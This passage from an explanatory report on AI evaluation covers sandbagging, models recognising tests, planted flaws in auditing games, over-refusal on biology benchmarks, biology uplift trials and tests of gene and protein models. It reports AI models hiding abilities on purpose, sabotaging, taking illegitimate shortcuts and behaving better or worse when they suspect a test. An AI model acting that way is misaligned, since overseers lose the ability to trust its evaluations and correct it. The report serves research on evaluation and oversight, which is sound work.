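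A large gain therefore proves that the first score was too low, but doesn't explain why. That may be enough for a decision about dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training before they measure, to remove any sandbagging rather than detect it. In their experiments, the training always restored the hidden ability. They warn that sandbagging planted by a red team may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a correct answer to train it on.

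The cause of a missed ability matters more when evaluators are deciding whether to trust the model. Poor prompting is the evaluators' fault and has no bearing on how the model will behave elsewhere, but a model that concealed an ability on purpose might conceal other things too.

### How often models recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, which makes testing before release more likely to miss dangerous abilities. Researchers measure this by asking the model, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by reading its activations. These methods can give opposite results. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AISI figures for two Claude models. The newer one mentioned being tested much less often than the older one, but identified tests far more often when asked afterwards.

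Anthropic's later figures come from an automated investigator that uses interpretability tools. It scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher means that signs of awareness in the model's activations are connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects these figures from the company's system cards. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen instead looked at written reasoning and compared a safety test with similar real work in the company's coding product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

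| What the researchers measured | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 12.5%, then 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | Claude Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 11.0%, then 2.3% |
| Wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test, during a test | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Wrote the same during real use | Six OpenAI models | 4.6% to 23.5% |
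| Internal signs of awareness connected to a choice | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | 32%, 35%, 36%, 43% |

The rows use different tests and definitions, so only figures from the same method can be compared. The rates in real use show that models also mistake real work for a test. Some test environments raise much less suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks. Outside researchers sometimes cannot check a model's reasoning for such suspicion. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), researchers often had no access to the reasoning or saw only a summary.

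The Opus figures show why fewer remarks about testing are poor evidence of improvement. In the Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledged that the better result is "confounded" by evidence of awareness that the model did not express. The readings of internal activity are meant to detect such awareness, but the weak results from Qwen3.5-27B are a reason to want a published error rate for Anthropic's method as well.

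### What recognition does to behaviour

How often models recognise a test matters only if recognising it changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning about being tested made models take covert actions less often. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that it made Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being tested in the reasoning of several open models had little effect on their answers.

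Anthropic researchers adjusted the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to express awareness that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, so the tests without this adjustment had made it look better behaved than it was.

A quick experiment on a newer model provides a more dramatic example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts, and in 53 per cent when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The test used one task and a very obvious hint, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

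In OpenAI's comparison, all six models respected warnings less often in a safety test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual concern is that models behave better when tested. The models' interpretation of the test's purpose may explain the gap. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore the warning, they succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly. The models may also have guessed correctly more often when the warning was clearer and therefore easier to respect.

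A model that recognises a test can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it is, and how often it recognises tests doesn't show which. cheema makes this complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2, which reports awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts but gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. A developer could estimate this by running the same tests with the awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and publishing both results.

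### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

All of the auditing games depend on flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Several things make planted flaws easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its activations in ways that researchers can read, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Anthropic's saboteur models were trained on examples written by a model explicitly told to do damage, which may be why some of them confessed. They also misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

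Other features make these experiments harder than real evaluations. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to hide the sandbagging, whereas nobody tries to hide an accidental flaw. Taylor and colleagues also point out that their models had learned to underperform directly. A model that decided to underperform by reasoning about its situation might leave a written record of the decision, although it might also resist the auditors more actively.

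*AuditBench* shows that an auditor's success depends heavily on how a flaw is planted. With the same 14 behaviours and the same auditor, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Nobody knows which method produces flaws most like natural ones, so a detection rate for one kind of planted flaw should not be assumed to hold for real models.

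Knowing whether a target was easy or hard still helps in interpreting the results. Success against an easy target is weak evidence of success against hard ones, so the Anthropic audit supports only the claim its researchers make, that they would probably notice a model that sabotaged them openly. Likewise, the auditors' failure against hard targets in the sandbagging game does not show that they would miss a crude sandbagger, and the practice game suggests they might catch one. Failure against an easy target is more informative, which is why the interpretability results on Qwen3.5-27B are discouraging.

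Flaws may also be much more common in auditing games than in practice. As with AI judges, false alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If auditors catch 75 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flag 20 per cent of models without flaws, 79 per cent of their alarms are correct when half of the models are flawed, but only 16 per cent when 1 in 20 is.

Natural flaws can serve as test cases once someone has discovered them. OpenAI did this when it checked whether simulated conversations would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Anthropic's red-teaming agent also found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, including a tendency the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that the method can work outside a game with planted flaws, but it gives no detection rate, because nobody knows how many other natural flaws the agent missed. A developer could get closer to a detection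 rate by keeping old models whose flaws were discovered only after release and giving them to auditors who have not heard of those flaws.

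## Trials with people: how much AI adds in biology

Red-teaming can show that a model will explain a dangerous biological procedure. Any uplift from that explanation depends on whether the user could carry out the procedure and whether they could have managed without the model.

Researchers test biological risk in four main ways, each closer to real action than the last. They check whether a model refuses dangerous questions, whether it can answer them correctly, whether it helps people with tasks at a computer, and whether it helps them in a wet lab, where they handle physical materials.

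### Uplift as a ratio or a difference

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The people without AI should still have search engines, published papers and ordinary software.

The ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units, but it doesn't show how many more people would succeed. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent on a hard task and from 50 to 70 per cent on an easy one. The ratios are 5 and 1.4, but among 1,000 people who try each task, AI adds four successes on the hard task and 200 on the easy one. Trials should report the success rates with and without AI, so that readers can calculate either the ratio or the difference.

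If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a warning that the system has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, the result could also be due to luck. If 5 per cent of people can do a task unaided, there is about a 36 per cent chance that nobody in a control group of 20 will succeed.

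The paper also recommends giving the task to the AI alone, to see whether the people contributed anything. Researchers can then divide the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. A result below 1 means that people with AI scored lower than the better of the two did alone.

The tools that the control group is allowed to use also affect what a trial measures. The trials described below all compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet, so they measure how much AI helps beyond internet access. A developer with a new model may want to know how much it helps beyond the models people already have, which would require a control group with older models.

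### Refusal and knowledge tests

Of the four kinds of test, refusal tests cost the least and are the least direct measure of what people can do with a model's help. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sent 542 prompts, all written by experts with PhDs, to 52 models, ten times each. They judged that models should refuse 398 of the prompts when a member of the public sends them, and answer the other 144. Refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6 per cent to 96.4 per cent across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest rate, also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones.

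These rates can change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested the leading models in May 2026 and retested four of them on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same.

Marshall and colleagues say that refusal rates do not measure uplift. Their scoring counts a reply as an answer if it contains the substance requested, even if it is wrong or incomplete. Someone refused by one model can also try another. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total to only 388. The most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or openly downloadable, so their answers may have been less useful.

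Knowledge tests measure the quality of a model's answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. According to METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on questions from the experts' own specialties. By spring 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test alone, had averaged 22 per cent.

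Strict scoring makes the experts' average sound worse than it is. Each question lists several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. A random guess is right 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. The scores do show that the models can answer many questions about laboratory problems, but not whether a beginner could describe a problem well enough to get the right answer, or act on it.

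### Trials of written plans

The first trials with people asked them to plan a biological attack on paper. In 2024 RAND ran a red-team exercise that, unlike most, had a control group. The 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Some could use an AI model as well as the internet, but judges found no statistically significant difference in viability between their plans and the control group's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, found at most a mild uplift in accuracy, which was also not significant.

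RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI's used a research version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's trial therefore came closer to testing what the model could do. In that trial, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the pattern fits an argument in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the benefit depends on what the user already knows. People from a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

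Anthropic has since found larger effects in experts. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a computer-based virology task with the model as with the internet alone. The company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 biologists with PhDs planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, and the difference was statistically significant.

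The judges considered none of these plans fully viable. A ratio of 1.7 between scores doesn't mean that an attack would be 1.7 times as likely to succeed. A plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would ruin it, so a rise in the average score may leave the chance of success at zero or raise it a lot. Anthropic ran these trials on its own models, and the participants did no laboratory work.

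### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology questions and problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI. The participants with AI could consult several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

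Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and AI multiplied them by about four. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, making it roughly 3.4 times as high. The two measures are close when success is rare, but a rise from 50 to 80 per cent would also give an odds ratio of 4, although accuracy would be only 1.6 times as high.

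The effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| A programming task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets on which AI did not improve results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had given every participant the published paper the task was based on. If so, much of AI's benefit to novices may come from finding the right source, and it adds little once they have that source. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, which may also explain the result.

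Experts had taken four of the eight sets without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the gap may be due to time rather than knowledge.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and the models alone scored 49 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 42 and 61 per cent. On both tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the best model's answers, but they had no easy way of knowing which answers were right. Novices with AI outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by 28 to 21 per cent. However, a few participants had found some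 of those questions online, and the organisers stopped collecting answers early, so this exception may not be reliable.

Only ten people answered the multiple-choice and written questions, which make up six of the eight sets. Each person worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people matter less. But ten people are a small sample, and the researchers alternated the conditions in a fixed order instead of assigning them at random. Some participants in the study also had experience writing prompts or testing models. The trial is good evidence that AI can greatly improve novices' answers, but weaker evidence of how much it would improve a typical novice's.

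Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure counts participants whose writing AI models classified as showing no sign of difficulty. Some may have had trouble and not mentioned it, and others may have worked only on questions that no safeguard covered.

### Eight weeks in a wet lab

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had worked in a wet lab before. They had about three days to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, the AI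 group would still have a lead at least that large by chance about one time in four. The paper gives the internet-only group's total after two attempts as three, but the counts it reports add up to two.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

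The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless research virus. Together they represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For each task, participants received only a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to work out the rest themselves. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

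Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The difference was close to significant for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference in success at growing cells was significant.

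### Why this does not show zero uplift

So few people finished that the main result could easily have gone the other way. If one more person with AI had completed the core tasks and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23 in favour of AI instead of 0.79 against it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

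They therefore built a statistical model after the trial that combined the results from all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It gives an estimated ratio with a 95 per cent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the model is right:

| What the ratio describes | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
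| Completing the core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success on a typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The often-quoted 1.4-fold uplift comes from the last row. It is a prediction for a similar task that was not in the trial, and the model's estimated probability that AI helps on such a task is 85.5 per cent. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered.

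They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, counts 16 out of 17 in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and describes the trend as positive. These counts are weaker evidence than they sound, because someone who never starts a task also fails all its later steps, so one group's early lead tends to carry through the rest of the task.

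To claim that a model gives no worrying uplift, researchers have to decide how much uplift would be worrying and show that their data exclude it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test for this, and gives a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might matter. The wet-lab trial is reassuring by that standard, because all three of its intervals stop well short of 5. But all three include 2, so the trial is not reassuring if a doubling would matter.

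Detecting a doubling in the success rate would take a much larger trial. The paper recommends a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, then by the usual formula a trial needs about 55 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase, and about 530 to detect a doubling. No wet-lab trial has had close to 530 people in each group.

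### Why the tests disagree

Models that outscored most experts on virology questions in 2025 did not significantly help novices in a laboratory that summer. Chance may explain part of the gap between the results of the two trials with novices. As a ratio of success rates, the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured could be as low as about 2.4, just inside the range that Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task. But for chance to explain the whole gap, the two estimates would have to be wrong in opposite directions, so other causes probably contributed.

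One is practical skill. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a video shows them, and both groups in the wet-lab trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to put into words, and many people think the need for it protects the public from untrained attackers.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. They say the term covers both basic techniques, which many students learn within weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years to acquire but isn't needed for the simplest kinds of misuse. The wet-lab trial partly supports them. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, so being able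 to learn each technique doesn't guarantee being able to combine them. The participants also had no teachers, unlike most students.

Another reason is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, the only one that fewer people finished with AI than without it. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

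In the original analysis, 56 people with AI had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the other 44 had failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so 27 of the 44 had followed a plan that could not have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), not 12 out of 56 (21 per cent).

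The 29 who planned correctly may also have been the more able participants, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41 per cent. Still, the finding matters because uplift could grow as models improve if wrong answers were a large part of the obstacle, whereas a better chatbot would help very little if the main obstacle were practical skill. Bad advice on one task can also cancel the benefit of good advice on the others, because the main measure required people to complete all three.

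Novices made the problem worse by using the models poorly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the errors, but a beginner has little to check an answer against. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could interpret images. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with AI found it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

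Finally, newer models have replaced all those in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written prompts better. But nobody has yet published a trial in which novices used 2026 models in a wet lab, so it is unknown how much these better answers would improve novices' lab work.

There also seems to be no public wet-lab trial with experienced biologists, which may be the more serious gap. An expert who has the practical skills and can recognise a wrong answer avoids two of the obstacles that held the novices back, and Anthropic's trials found that AI improved experts' written plans. But an expert needs less help, so the ratio might be smaller even if the result were more dangerous.

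### Cost, delay and harmless stand-ins

Marshall and colleagues conclude that uplift trials, which they describe as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, cannot replace tests of the models themselves. METR also says that such studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The wet-lab trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

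*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes to shorten the delay by predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a formula to past trials, apply it to each new model, and run another trial only when the predicted uplift was high enough to worry about. This is sensible in principle, but fitting the formula requires many trials. Only a handful have been run so far, with different tasks and measures, and the largest wet-lab trial found far less uplift than people had expected from the benchmark scores.

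Human forecasters did no better. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted success rates on the core tasks of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Both predictions were too high.

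Researchers also cannot ethically ask people to make something dangerous, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills and then have to argue that the result applies to the dangerous one. The organisers of the wet-lab trial made it easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the DNA task and not asking participants to join the steps into one continuous process. But participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder. The success rates in the trial are therefore a poor guide to those of a real attacker. The uplift might be a better guide, since both groups worked under the same conditions, but AI could help more with the steps that the trial left out than with those it tested, or less.

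Romero-Severson and colleagues list what a good stand-in task needs. It must be safe even if people make mistakes, and it should resemble something a plausible attacker would do. Hardly anyone should be able to complete it without AI. It should have separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still try the next, and success should be something observers can measure rather than judge. Their own task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly do it. The core tasks in the larger trial were so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. Finding a task between these extremes may take several pilot studies, which adds to the cost.

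*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests checking harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks by measuring how well performance on one predicts performance on a similar one. Its example of a passing result is a prediction that explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance. Up to three quarters could then remain unexplained, and researchers still could not check whether performance on the harmless tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

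The two papers also disagree about statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in this field. They would rather collect detailed records of what people did and where they failed. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for trials large enough that they are unlikely to miss a dangerous effect. A developer who wants to rule out a given level of uplift needs many participants, because a detailed description of ten people can't exclude much. But researchers learned more about why AI had failed to help from the larger trial's detailed records than from its main result.

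Those records can also make up for some of the delay. Researchers can send the novices' original questions to each new model and check whether it corrects the advice that misled them, which takes days instead of months. Like any test with recorded conversations, this can't show what a novice would have asked next after a better answer. Researchers can use it to judge when the models have improved enough to justify the expense of another trial.

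## Evaluating AI models that work on genes and proteins

The trials with people tested chatbots, which answer in words. Biological design models are AI models trained on DNA, RNA or protein data to predict or generate biological sequences or structures. Biologists write DNA sequences using four letters, one for each chemical unit, and protein sequences using 20, one for each common amino acid. A model trained on millions of these sequences learns which letters tend to occur together, much as a language model learns which words do.

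These models differ in what they take as input and what they produce. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Other models propose proteins that might fold into a desired shape, estimate the effects of a mutation, or generate new DNA sequences. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, report that models trained on protein sequences can predict, generate and improve working proteins with little human input. These abilities are valuable in medicine. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes a model that produced a new hypothesis in 2025 about how cancer cells behave, which suggested a possible route to treatment.

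The threat model is often different too. The usual worry about chatbots is that they could help people with little training do what experts can already do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that some biological tools could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. A trial that compares novices with and without a chatbot does not measure that risk.

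### Why chatbot red-teaming transfers poorly

Most biological design models don't refuse requests, so red-teamers have no refusals to get past. The user enters a sequence or structure without stating a purpose, and the model returns the result of a calculation. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has developed a way to screen what users enter into protein design tools, and NTI's *Risky Business* calls it the first of its kind. Where a model has no safeguard, an evaluation can only test what the model can do.

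The output is also hard to judge. An expert can read a chatbot's answer and say whether it is harmful, but a string of amino acids doesn't show what the protein would do. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, points out that judging a generated sequence takes software that predicts its structure and toxicity, and that existing safety benchmarks for language models don't include such software.

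Even with that software, evaluators have only a prediction. According to *Protein Design Enters the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a review from June 2026, laboratory work often exposes faults in designs that looked good on a computer, such as proteins that clump together or that cells produce in very small amounts. An evaluator who counted every promising design as a working one would therefore overstate what the model can do. To learn how often the predictions are wrong, someone has to make the proteins and test them.

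If the designs are dangerous, making them risks the kind of accident that safety evaluations are supposed to prevent. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations for this reason. Like the wet-lab trials, these use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

A test designed for one biological model may also be useless for another. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, give the example of testing whether a protein design tool can produce new toxins. Software that assembles genomes doesn't design proteins, so that test makes no sense for it. Each test also needs an operator who can get good results from the tool, since a poor score from an unskilled one would be another case of weak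 elicitation.

RAND faced this variety when it tested whether AI agents based on language models could use biological tools. In one set of questions, the agents had to choose suitable tools for different tasks. To see whether the agents could operate the tools, the researchers prepared separate case studies with simple tasks for two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins.

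The skill needed to run these tools has probably limited their misuse, but language models are lowering that requirement. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein design tools, concludes that the leading models can lower the barrier by finding information, identifying the right tool and operating it. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, warns against treating technical complexity as a safeguard. Evaluators therefore need to test the language model and the biological tool together as well as separately.

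### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Some developers try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by excluding the relevant data from its training. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA from many forms of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. This seemed to work, because Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. But Evo 2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further.

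Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether the missing ability could be recovered. Their threat model is an attacker who has downloaded such a model and wants help in designing a virus. They built a set of tests called BioRiskEval, which measures three abilities:

- predicting the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, with more than 10 million sequences
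- predicting the effects of mutations in such viruses, with about 156,000 mutations from 16 sets of laboratory measurements
- predicting virulence, with 369 records of how lethal influenza viruses were to mice.

The evaluation covered the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, both as released and after further training on viral data. It also used linear probes to test whether the model's internal activity already contained useful information about viruses.

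For the first ability, they measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next letter in a sequence. A model that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicted the next letter with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. After a little further training on some viruses, Evo 2 could predict the sequences of close relatives it had never seen as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had been trained on. For more distant relatives, perplexity fell by about 20 per cent in one experiment but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. In another experiment, it did not fall significantly.

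For the other two abilities, Wei and colleagues compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are no help, and 1 means that they match perfectly:

| Ability | What produced the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | Evo 2 as released | 0.034 |
| Effects of mutations | Evo 2 after further training | 0.164 |
| Effects of mutations | Probe on Evo 2 as released | 0.159 |
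| Effects of mutations | Probe on a chatbot model | about 0.10 |
| Virulence | Probe on Evo 2 as released | 0.46 |
| Virulence | Probe on a chatbot model | about 0.26 |

The figures for Meta's chatbot model, Llama 3.1, are calculated from Wei and colleagues' report that Evo 2's results were 52.8 and 77 per cent better. The two abilities are measured with different kinds of correlation, so only figures for the same ability can be compared.

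Further training raised the correlation for mutations nearly fivefold and took about 29 hours on one data-centre chip. The result was close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. The probe did about as well without further training, so the model's low score on release understated what someone could extract from it. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had learned relevant knowledge despite the exclusion.

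The chatbot results make that conclusion less striking. Llama was not trained on DNA sequences, yet a probe on Llama achieved roughly two thirds of the correlation of a probe on Evo 2 for mutations, and more than half for virulence. Much of the probes' performance may therefore have come from the examples used to fit them, so only the difference between the two models is good evidence of what Evo 2 had learned.

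The recovered ability was also weak. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in how the mutations rank, and 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in virulence. Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are limited and not easy to exploit for malicious purposes. They tested only one model, and their virulence data covered only influenza. They did not test whether the model could generate viral proteins or predict which species a virus could infect.

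Another weakness of the comparison with ESM 2 is that ESM 2 processes protein sequences instead of DNA, so the two models differ in more than their training data. A version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included would show how much ability the exclusion removed and how much of it further training restored.

The study shows that data exclusion is an unreliable safeguard for an open-weight model when the missing data are public, since users can put the data back. Wei and colleagues note that it has sometimes withstood hostile retraining in language models. Data exclusion should work better if outsiders can't retrain the model or read its activations. NTI has proposed a framework for managed access, in which developers check that users are legitimate and give them different levels of access according to risk. Restricting the data is another option. A RAND report of August 2026 recommends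 protecting both biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), although the same tools and data contribute to medical advances.

### Assess first, then test

There are many tools and few specialists to test them, so evaluators have to choose which to test. In 2024 Smith and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, recommended that the UK government begin with risk assessments based on published research and conversations with experts. These assessments cost less than tests, so they can cover many more tools. The government would then test a type of tool only if it looked dangerous and the research and experts had not provided enough information for a decision.

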